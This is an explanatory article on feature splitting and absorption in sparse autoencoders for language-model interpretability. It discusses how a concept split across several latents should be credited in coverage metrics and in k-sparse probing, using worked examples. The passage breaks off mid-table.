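# Crediting a concept to groups of latents after feature splitting

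## What is feature splitting, and what does it mean to cover a concept?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, want to tell which concepts a token's activations represent, such as that the text is French or that the word starts with S. Reading the numbers one at a time rarely works. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets a direction that runs across many neurons, and the directions overlap.

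A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network for separating these directions. Researchers train it without labels on a very large number of the model's activations. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and people also call it a dictionary because of that set.

### Encoding and decoding

Take one activation, a vector $a$. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) in *A is for Absorption*, the SAE computes

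$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_{enc}$ belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent, and the product of that row with $a$ measures how far the activation points in the latent's direction. The bias $b_{enc}$ shifts the result, and $\sigma$ replaces low values with zero (all negative values, in the common case of ReLU). The output $f$ is a long list with one entry per latent, nearly all of them zero. A latent fires on an input when its entry is above zero.

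The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of one latent, so the line is equivalent to $\hat{a} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i d_i$. Each latent adds its direction to the reconstruction, scaled by how strongly it fires, so a latent that doesn't fire adds nothing.

The width of a dictionary is its total number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input. Training lowers two quantities together, the reconstruction error and a penalty on firing:

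$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The decoder directions have length one because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the directions to match. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input.

Older papers use "feature" both for a unit in the dictionary and for a concept that a human would name. Chanin and colleagues reserve "latent" for the unit, which is clearer. The term "feature splitting" comes from the older usage and refers to the splitting of a latent.

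### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first described feature splitting. They trained SAEs of different widths on the same 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model, with the same penalty, and looked for latents that respond to base64, a way of writing binary data with letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had one, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

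The three latents at first looked like a bug, because one of them responded to base64 but skipped some base64 strings for no visible reason. On closer inspection, that latent fired mostly on letters, and another fired mostly on digits. The third was harder to interpret, but a token that decodes to six spaces helped show that it responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary readable text. Together the three roughly cover the inputs on which the small dictionary's single latent fires.

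Base64 is a simple case because one latent in the narrow dictionary corresponds to a small set in the wider one. Bricken and colleagues also found that latents can merge as well as split from one width to the next, so a latent in a wide dictionary can correspond to several in a narrow one. The sets can also be large. One of their wider dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly respond to the word "the", each in a different kind of text.

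*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectures that an SAE of unlimited width would find an ideal set of fine-grained features, and that a narrower SAE summarizes this set with coarser ones. On this view splitting is desirable, because a wider SAE shows the features in finer detail. The paper also raises the possibility that the sparsity penalty pushes the dictionary too far towards specific features.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours specialised latents

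Suppose the activation for the word "the" in a physics text is the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for physics, which are at right angles and each have length one. If a dictionary has one latent for each direction, both fire at strength 1 and the penalty is 2. If it instead has a single latent for "the in physics", pointing along the diagonal, that latent rebuilds the activation just as well by firing at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty is lower. Designs that cap the number of firing latents also favour the single latent, because it uses one slot instead of two. *C²R* (2026), which proposes an SAE training method that resists splitting, proves that both kinds of constraint favour the specialised solution whenever the reconstruction is equally good.

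The specialised solution needs more latents, though. A narrow dictionary has too few to include one for every combination of word and subject, so it uses general ones, while a wider dictionary has room for specialised ones.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that with unlimited width there is an optimal dictionary with one latent per data point, or fewer if several data points lie along the same ray. This is because when two latents fire on an input, a single latent pointing in that input's direction could represent it with a lower loss. He also shows that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a broad latent and a narrower one that fires only alongside it, such as "dog" and "labrador", unless they point in the same direction. Splitting the broad latent into mutually exclusive breeds removes the conflict. The analysis leaves out the encoder, and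 real training may not reach the optimum. Still, a check of all pairs among about 3,700 latents in an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small found none that violated his condition.

In absorption, which is closely related to splitting, a general latent does not activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates in its place.

All this weakens the microscope picture somewhat. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, recounts an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents got a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two. The objective rewarded splitting even though there was no finer structure to discover. Makelov and colleagues also found that a yes-or-no property in GPT-2 small,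 concerning the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident theme. So the latents in a split group may each have a clear interpretation, as with base64, or they may have none.

### Two latents for the letter L

Chanin and colleagues found a very simple example of splitting. They studied 26 concepts, "starts with A" through "starts with Z", whose labels anyone can check. Most of their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted with labels on the model's raw activations. They then searched the SAE's dictionary for latents whose encoder direction lines up with the probe.

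Usually one or two latents stood out. In the SAE for layer 0 with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 105, the letter L had two. Latent 7112 appears to fire on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L"; the texts that activate 7657 most strongly include "LC, an aluminum boat". These descriptions come from inspecting the strongest examples, which can make a latent look more consistent than it is. But a classifier fitted on both latents' activations also predicted the letter with a clearly higher F1 score (explained below) than a classifier fitted on one.

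Chanin and colleagues do not regard this split as a defect. Both latents are easy to identify, and for some purposes a pair that distinguishes uppercase from lowercase is more useful than a single "starts with L" latent. But the split makes it awkward to give a yes-or-no answer to whether the dictionary has a latent for "starts with L".

### Precision, recall and F1

To answer that, one treats the latent as a classifier. It fires or it doesn't, the concept is present or it isn't, and one counts. Precision is the share of firings that are correct. Recall is the share of positive examples on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean,

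$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which is high only when both are high.

In a hypothetical sample, 100 tokens start with L, 60 lowercase and 40 uppercase, and many others do not. The lowercase latent fires on 60 tokens, 57 of them correct, and the uppercase latent fires on 40, 38 of them correct. The two latents never fire on the same token.

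| What one credits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase latent alone | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Uppercase latent alone | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Either latent firing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Each latent is nearly always right when it fires. Low recall reduces the single-latent scores, and recall is low only because the other latent fires on the remaining tokens. This happens with any clean split. If $m$ latents divide a concept equally, without errors or overlap, each has precision 1 and recall $1/m$, so its F1 is $2/(m+1)$, which is 0.67 for two latents, 0.5 for three, and 0.18 for ten.

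Real latents are messier, partly because "fires" needs a cutoff. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of SAEs on artificial data, uses the natural cutoff of zero, so any positive activation counts. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Its precision at a cutoff of zero was therefore 0.81. Where the latent was barely active, the share of Arabic script was 25%, and above an activation of 5 it was 98%. Raising the cutoff increases precision but lowers recall. Recall was incomplete even at a cutoff of zero. In a handful of random examples, the latent missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places.

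### Coverage of a list

Coverage is the share of concepts on a list that count as present in the dictionary under some criterion. The criterion consists of a score, a passing threshold and a group size $k$, which is the number of latents that may share credit for a concept.

Most published versions fix $k$ at 1. Board games are popular test cases because a network trained on game transcripts has to keep track of the board, and the full list of facts about the board is known. For chess, *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) lists one property per square and type of piece, giving $8 \times 8 \times 12 = 768$ properties, then averages the F1 of the best single latent for each. No threshold decides whether a property counts as covered, so the result is an average score rather than a share of properties covered. It reaches 1 only if every property has a latent that classifies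 it perfectly. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) applies a version of the same measure to 192 properties of the Othello board, and separately scores how well all the firing latents together reconstruct the position.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies numerical summaries of satellite data, counts a class as covered if at least one latent reaches an AUROC of 0.60. AUROC is the chance that the latent is more active on a random positive example than on a random negative one, with ties counting half. On one set of these summaries, the SAEs covered between 111 and 146 of 159 classes, while the raw numbers in the summaries, without an SAE, covered 151. The threshold is lenient, especially towards splitting. After a clean split, a latent that catches only a fifth of a concept's positives and never fires wrongly still reaches 0.60, though its F1 of 0.33 would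 fail almost any test based on F1.

Group size affects the result at least as much. In an imaginary list of five concepts, one latent carries the first, two share the second, three share the third and ten share the fourth, always equally and without errors. The fifth is missing from the dictionary. The table gives the best F1 that a group of each size can reach when the concept counts as present wherever any member fires.

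| Concept | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Any $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one latent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Split over two | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Split over three | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Split over ten | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage (F1 of at least 0.9) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Mean F1 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The dictionary is the same in every column, so coverage rises from 20% to 80% only because the rule for giving credit changes. The zeros in the row for the missing concept are the least realistic part of the table, because in a dictionary of thousands of latents, a large enough group will fit almost any set of labels to some degree.

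Chanin and colleagues worry about uses in which a latent has to track a behaviour completely, such as detecting bias or deception. Splitting can prevent this. A monitor for the letter L that reads only latent 7112 misses the capitals, and a monitor that reads one latent of a split safety concept misses inputs on which only the others fire. Splitting can also make a concept seem absent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn against taking an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent, and the same caution applies to judging a whole dictionary. With the invented counts above and a pass mark of 0.8, an auditor who scores latents one at a time would report that the dictionary has no "starts with L" concept, even though two of its latents together catch 95 of the 100 tokens.

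## Should a concept split over several latents count as covered?

The auditor who reports "starts with L" as missing and a colleague who pools the two latents and reports the concept as present have both counted correctly. They disagree about what it should mean to cover a concept. Some researchers accept a split as long as the parts are easy to identify, some want one latent for each concept, and some think the answer depends on what the dictionary is for. The choice depends a lot on what the pieces of a split concept look like, and real pieces vary more than the base64 and letter examples suggest.

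### Accepting the split

Chanin and colleagues tolerate the split of the letter L between latents 7112 and 7657 only because it is easy to see what each latent does. They also describe a case where the parts are much harder to find. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires there instead. Its decoder direction also contains a little of the "starts with S" direction, and it fires strongly enough to supply about as much of that direction as latent 6510 normally does.

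Chanin and colleagues checked this by ablating latents (setting their activations to zero) and measuring how much less the model favoured the correct letter. On "short", ablating latent 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, the effect almost disappeared.

Latent 1085 carries "starts with S", but only for the word "short". Adding it to the group would be correct, but the group would gain only that word, and a complete group would need another such latent for every other absorbed word. Someone reading the strongest examples of latent 1085 would label it "short" and miss that it also carries "starts with S". This is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues do treat as a defect. They conclude that describing a model's behaviour may take many more latents than expected.

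### One latent for each concept

Zhang and Wang make the fullest case for the strict position in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). They start from attribution, which explains a model's output by dividing credit for it among units. Words make poor units. If an explanation credits the word "Socrates" in "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal", the model might have used the name, its role as subject of the premise, its place in the logical pattern or just the capital letter. Neurons are also poor units because of superposition. An SAE learns its units, so researchers can ask for units that match concepts. Zhang and Wang derive five conditions for such a match.

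| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No concept has more than one latent |
| Completeness | Every concept has a latent |
| Monosemanticity | No latent stands for more than one concept |
| No dead units | No latent goes unused |
| Per-input sparsity | Only a few latents fire on any input |

Apart from sparsity, these conditions describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. Sparsity is included because a reader could not follow an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term were clear.

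A split breaks non-redundancy. Zhang and Wang illustrate the problem with what they call feature sharding, in which several latents have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for colour, only latents for colour in particular kinds of sentence. Whenever the model uses colour, one of these latents fires, and the explanation includes not just colour but also the kind of sentence, which the model may not have used. Two outputs that depend on colour in the same way therefore get different explanations.

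Zhang and Wang found a pair of this kind in a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One latent fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean identical directions), but their encoder directions have a similarity of only 0.21. In the sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then scaled the two decoder directions to the same length, added each to the model's activations at positions where neither latent was firing, and measured the model's score for one chosen next word, "aim". The two directions raised the score by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and did so on 15 and 16 of the 18 prompts. On average, the pair raised it by about 0.47 more than matched control latents did.

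This is decent evidence that the model treats the two directions alike, although it comes from one family of prompts and one target word. But both latents have good names, so someone with the tolerant position would call this a clean split of "determiner" into two subtypes and credit the pair. In a broader analysis, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions fire at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fires mostly where the other also fires, a pattern that absorption can produce.

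Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the strict position has a problem with granularity. They compare the number of latents with an ideal number of concepts for the layer. With too many latents, some are dead or several share a concept. With too few, some concepts are missing or several share a latent. But nobody knows the ideal number. They say that in an ordinary language model, monosemanticity can only be judged relative to a set of concepts at some chosen level of detail. The same is true of non-redundancy. If the list of concepts contains "starts with L", then latents 7112 and 7657 are redundant. If it contains "starts with lowercase l" and "starts with uppercase L" instead, each latent matches one concept. If it contains all three, the dictionary is incomplete.

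One could try to avoid this by using whichever level of generality the model uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent then represents the general category, which may be the one that influences the model's behaviour. If the model uses only the general category, the split loses something, whatever the list contains. Testing this takes an intervention for each concept, like the one on the determiners, and few exist. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats split latents as fragments of coherent concepts. It attributes the splitting to training that handles each input separately, so that nothing makes it assign a concept to the same latent every time.

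### Do splits go away in larger dictionaries?

If splits disappeared in a large enough dictionary, the strict position would at least be practical. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found some evidence that they do. Their theory is that a fixed set of atomic features underlies a model's representations, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on text embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text) from two models, and looked for latents for the prefix "a" and for two-letter prefixes beneath it. The table gives the recall of individual latents on four of the two-letter prefixes.

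| Dictionary width | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 108 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1457 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | 1794 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | 413 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | 183 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

At width 512, one latent covers the prefix "a" well. At width 2,048, the most similar latent no longer covers most of "ab", "ap" and "as", which now have three specialised latents, and it takes all four to cover the prefix. As the width increases further, the F1 of the best single "a" latent rises again. Across the three hierarchies that Peng and colleagues tested (prefixes, places and species), the average F1 was highest at widths of about 65,000 or 131,000 for both broad and narrow concepts.

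However, the dip for "a" disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents per input as the largest ones. The limit had been 32 at width 2,048 and 128 at the largest widths, so a strict score for "a" at width 2,048 depends heavily on this training setting. The results also seem to conflict with Dorrell's argument that an optimal dictionary cannot normally contain both a broad latent and a narrower one that fires only when the broad one does. But the trained dictionaries that Peng and colleagues measured may be far from optimal.

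### Letting the use decide

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) expresses more doubt that a correct level exists. The paper compares dictionaries of different sizes by sorting the latents of a larger one into those that resemble latents in a smaller one and those that are new. It also trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to break single latents down further. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work with this technique, in which a latent for "Einstein" breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The paper concludes that larger SAEs are unlikely to supply one set of units that suits every interpretability task, and it calls the choice of dictionary size "subjective".

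This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues outright. They found that about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents have a match in every larger dictionary, so about 30% lack a match in at least one. If the level is partly a matter of choice, so is whether a split concept counts as covered, and it makes sense to ask what the dictionary will be used for.

A clean split causes little trouble for a person browsing latents to learn what a model represents. Researchers often browse them on dashboards, which show the texts on which each latent fires most strongly. A reader who finds one entry for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L" can easily conclude that together they cover the letter L. The general concept would be harder to notice if it were split over a hundred entries.

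A monitor, by contrast, needs every latent in the group, as the letter L showed, but the concept doesn't have to be in a single latent. If the group is complete and its members rarely fire when the concept is absent, an alarm that goes off when any member fires works as well as one based on a single perfect latent.

Splitting causes more problems for circuit tracing, which follows the steps of a computation from latent to latent. Each split adds nodes to the diagram, and the same computation can run through different nodes on different inputs. When the pieces have clear descriptions, the account is longer but still correct. But *DECODE* (2026) warns that splits with arbitrary boundaries undermine any application that assumes a latent captures a whole concept.

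The strict position is most convincing when the goal is to estimate how many concepts a model represents. Anyone who did this by counting latents would count "the" over a hundred times in one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries. Coverage is the number of listed concepts that are found, so crediting a group of latents doesn't count a concept twice. But it can credit a concept that isn't there, if the group fits the labels without having much to do with the concept.

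Making the verdict depend on the use seems right as far as it goes. But the monitor, the dashboard and the circuit diagram all require that someone can find the latents the concept split into, and can expect the same latents to be enough on unlabelled inputs. Whether both are possible depends on the particular latents.

### Subtypes with names

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting formally. If $\theta$ is the region of inputs on which a broad latent fires, and $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ are the regions for the more specific latents, then

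$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

The pieces together cover what the broad latent covered, and they barely overlap. The definition doesn't require that anybody can describe a piece.

Uppercase and lowercase L, the punctuation marks, the two-letter prefixes and the determiners all have pieces that people can describe as subtypes, so the tolerant position fits them well. But the group can only include subtypes that are present in the labelled data. If every labelled example of "starts with L" is in lowercase, the search finds latent 7112, measures a recall close to 1, and stops. The monitor then misses every capital L. Testing on held-out examples won't reveal the problem if they come from the same lowercase source.

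Someone who knows that the pieces are subtypes can think about which ones might be missing and collect examples of them. This works better for letters than for most concepts. In the base64 case from Bricken and colleagues, a careful person might think to check letters and digits separately, but hardly anyone would think of the third subtype, strings that decode to readable text. For a concept such as deception, nobody has a full list of subtypes.

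### Fragments without names

*DECODE* extends the idea of absorption to "incoherent splitting", where the boundary between two latents is arbitrary. For example, two latents might each fire on some mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the two sets.

In the best-documented example of a split concept, ten or more latents divided up a name's position in GPT-2 small (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*). The paper studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once, here Mary, and that name can come first or second in the sentence. Earlier research had found that the model uses this two-valued attribute to choose the name.

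Makelov and colleagues first used labels to build a dictionary. For each value of an attribute, such as position, they averaged the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. One direction per value worked well, since swapping one position's vector for the other's changed the model's answer as a real change of position would more than 80% of the time.

SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence did not learn this simple solution. At one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens, here to copy the right name), Makelov and colleagues got the fragments instead, even though the SAEs could have used those latents for other attributes.

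Overfitting to one training run or one dataset can't fully explain the fragments. Makelov and colleagues compared the position latents from runs with different random seeds and from runs on different training data, and in both comparisons the latents were more alike than chance would produce. But above-chance similarity is a low bar, and it doesn't show what the fragments have in common. Makelov and colleagues also warn that the split need not be a failure of the SAE, because position may not belong to the sparsest description of the model's activations.

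Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen with artificial data, on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents beat the ideal dictionary of two. The data are two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2, with random scatter of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The concept is which cloud a point belongs to, and the direction $\mu$ separates the clouds for more than 95% of points. The ideal SAE has one latent pointing at each centre. In the random dictionary, each latent points at a random sample from the data, and they tuned only one scaling factor.

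The random dictionary's lower error is less surprising given how little of each point the two ideal latents can rebuild. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 100 comes from the scatter and 4 from the distance of the centre. The ideal latents identify the concept, but they can only rebuild the part along $\mu$, which averages 5 (the 4 plus the scatter in that one dimension), so they leave 95% of the activation unexplained. A thousand random samples will include some that happen to resemble the scatter of any given point, so they reduce the error further. When Makelov and colleagues trained wide SAEs on this data, the SAEs also reliably ended up with many active latents. Real activations have more structure, but the same thing can happen wherever a concept accounts for a small part of what the SAE has to rebuild.

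The ten fragments perhaps count as covering position if the goal is to edit single prompts. For each prompt, Makelov and colleagues looked for the few latents to add or remove that would best turn its activation into another prompt's. They could edit position with six or fewer changes, though the labelled dictionary needed only one swap. Because the latents are chosen separately for each prompt, it doesn't matter for this purpose that other prompts use other fragments. SAEs trained on general web text did much worse and often needed 32 changes or more.

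The case for counting a split concept as covered is weak if the group of latents will be used as a monitor. Each fragment is in the group because it fired on some labelled prompts with the right position, and nothing else is known about it. Those prompts all follow one sentence pattern, so a test on new sentences of the same pattern is weak evidence about other sentences. Without a description of the fragments, there is no way to predict which new sentences none of them would fire on. By contrast, another latent in the same study fires when the name to predict starts with "E", and on ordinary web text it also fired just before words that start with "E". This evidence is anecdotal, but the description gave the researchers a prediction to check.

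A causal test might still justify the fragments if it showed that the model uses them for different things. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing this for the position split but did not find one.

### Tiles of a continuous concept

Some concepts have no natural parts. Years, temperatures and colours vary smoothly, and days of the week run in a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined concepts like these in layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* The activations for each concept lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, which they call a manifold. The manifold also affects the model's behaviour. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed gradually too.

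An SAE can represent such a surface in different ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed set of latents fires for every value of the concept, and the value can be read from how strongly each one fires. In shattering, each latent covers its own region of the surface, with little overlap. In dilution, many latents fire in overlapping patterns, and no small set represents the whole surface.

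They trained SAEs of five designs, with L0 from 64 to 256, and kept only those that reconstructed the activations well. Then, for each concept, they built a group of latents one at a time, always adding the one that explained the most of what was left. A concept that varies in two dimensions should need about two latents under capture. Reconstruction kept improving far beyond that number before it levelled off, so these SAEs were in the dilution regime. The individual latents were still rather selective. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that indicated the decade. For days of the week, different latents covered the regions around different days.

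Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that some of this is unavoidable. Suppose a concept needs $d$ dimensions, its activations have length $t$, and the SAE may use at most $b$ latents at once to represent it, with $b$ smaller than $d$. To rebuild every value with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

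$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-b)/b}$$

latents for this one concept, where $C$ does not depend on the error. They assume that the concept's values fill at least a small patch of directions in its space. The exponent grows with $d$, so the number of latents grows exponentially with the dimension.

A circle is the simplest example, with $d = 2$ and $b = 1$. One latent can rebuild only points along its own direction, so the error at any other point grows with its angle from the nearest latent. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius all the way round takes 32 latents, and keeping it within 1% takes about 315. If two latents may fire together, three latents spaced evenly around the circle rebuild every point exactly.

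Dalili and Mahdavi saw the effect in SAEs trained on artificial data. Lowering L0 from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents that made up 90% of a 16-dimensional concept's representation from about 32 to about 647. For a 4-dimensional concept, the number stayed near 8.

They also prove that the usual penalty on firing strength encourages extra latents even when any number can fire. Suppose two latents at right angles already span the circle's plane. The penalty makes each fire too weakly by an amount $\lambda$, leaving a combined error of length $\lambda\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal. A third latent on the diagonal can remove some of this error and adds a penalty of only $\lambda$ per unit of firing, so including it lowers the loss. This is close to the reason "the in physics" was favored over two separate latents, and here too the extra latent adds no information about the concept. The proof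 doesn't extend to designs that cap the number of active latents instead.

No single latent represents the whole concept "year" or "weekday", so a strict criterion that requires one would mark most continuous concepts as missing from most dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues conclude instead that only the group as a whole has the meaning. I would also distinguish the presence of a concept from its value, since a group can capture the two to different degrees. In a test on GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi chose up to six latents to detect a family, such as weekdays, and used them to predict which member was present. The best ordinary SAE design had an average accuracy of 68.9%, while their own design, which trains latents in groups, reached 86.2%.

 

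Tiles are easier to trust on new inputs than fragments, because the space between them has a known order, but finding them all still takes a lot of labelled data. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if a concept has $N$ tiles and one fires at a time, then seeing every tile at least once with probability $1-\delta$ takes at least $(N-1)\log\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}$ examples. At 95% probability, the 32 latents around the circle require at least 199 examples of the concept, and 100 tiles require at least 748. With fewer examples, the group will probably lack some tiles and miss the values they cover.

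The values a group misses are often predictable. A group for "year" built from twentieth-century dates will probably include the latents for each last digit and for each decade up to the 1990s. Given the year 2031, the latent for a final 1 should still fire, but the group will lack any latent for the 2030s. The group may therefore detect a year but fail to distinguish 2031 from 1931.

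## How does k-sparse probing credit a group of latents?

Whether a concept splits into subtypes, fragments or tiles, researchers have to find the latents it split into before they can judge them. A dictionary may have 16,000 latents or a million, and nobody knows in advance which ones to look at. The usual search method is k-sparse probing, which uses labelled examples to pick a few latents, fits a classifier on only those latents, and credits the group with the classifier's score.

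Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced k-sparse probing for the neurons of language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They probed seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for more than 100 concepts. With a group size of one, they located single neurons that respond to French text or to Go code. Larger groups showed how widely the models spread a concept across their neurons. Other researchers later applied the method to SAEs.

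### From labelled examples to a score

For the letter L, one starts with tokens that begin with L and tokens that don't. Chanin and colleagues put each token in a short prompt about its first letter, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded the model's activations at that token. They used 80% of the tokens for fitting and kept 20% for testing. After the SAE has encoded these activations, a selection rule (discussed below) picks a group $S$ of $k$ latents. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the concept is present:

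$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j f_j)}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the activation of latent $j$. Fitting sets the weights $w_j$ and the bias $b$ to the values that make the training labels most probable. The classifier predicts "present" when $p$ is above one half, or equivalently when $b + \sum w_j f_j$ is above zero. Its F1 or accuracy on the held-out tokens is the group's score. SAE training doesn't use the labels, but the selection and the fit both do.

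A careless choice of examples can spoil the result. In Gurnee and colleagues' example of a probe for politicians, a neuron for people in general will score well if the negative examples are random tokens, and a neuron for anything political will score well if every example is a person's name. The held-out data also have to be independent of the data used for fitting. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the latents that match a concept in images, for example, tests on patches from images that contributed no patches to the fit.

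When a concept applies to a whole text, researchers often average each latent's activation over the text's tokens, which can hide a split. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, after averaging, one can't tell a neuron for French nouns from a neuron for French verbs. If a dictionary has one latent for each, either latent alone would identify French texts almost perfectly, because nearly every French text contains both nouns and verbs. With single-token probing, both latents would be needed to identify the nouns and verbs as French.

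### Choosing the k latents

Trying every group is infeasible because a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs and about $10^{19}$ groups of five. The common shortcuts rank the latents and take the top $k$.

One rule ranks them by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples. With $P$ the set of positives, $N$ the set of negatives and $f_{ij}$ the activation of latent $j$ on example $i$, the score is

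$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} f_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} f_{ij}$$

Some versions take the absolute value, which also admits latents that are more active when the concept is absent.

The other rule fits a logistic regression on all the latents with an L1 penalty, which adds a term proportional to $\sum_j |w_j|$ to the loss and drives most weights to zero. It then selects the $k$ latents with the largest absolute weights and fits a new classifier on those alone. Chanin and colleagues used this rule.

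The two can easily differ. For example, suppose there are 100 tokens that start with L, 60 lowercase and 40 uppercase, among many others, and three latents that fire at strength 2 with no false positives.

| Latent | Fires on | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | All 60 lowercase tokens | 1.2 |
| A′ | 55 of the same 60 tokens | 1.1 |
| B | All 40 uppercase tokens | 0.8 |

With $k=2$, the mean difference picks A and A′. The pair catches the same 60 of the 100 tokens that A catches alone, and its F1 is 0.75. The L1 rule picks A and B, which together have an F1 of 1. It drops A′ because any weight on A′ would reduce the loss more if it were on A, for the same L1 penalty. The mean difference scores each latent separately, so it can fill a group with near-copies and leave out a latent that catches the tokens they miss.

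The mean-difference ranking also depends on how strongly a latent fires. A latent that fired at strength 20 on only ten of the L tokens would have a mean difference of 2.0 and rank first, although it misses 90% of the concept. The L1 rule tends to rank strongly firing latents too low, because it ranks by weight and they need only small weights to have the same effect. It also doesn't always handle redundancy well. If A′ were an exact copy of A, the penalty would be the same however the fit divided the weight between them, and two half-weights might both rank below B.

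Gurnee and colleagues compared several rules for choosing groups of neurons. They averaged the F1 over models and concepts, using the best layer for each. The table also includes groups of random neurons and a search for the best possible group, which they stopped after one minute.

| Selection rule | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
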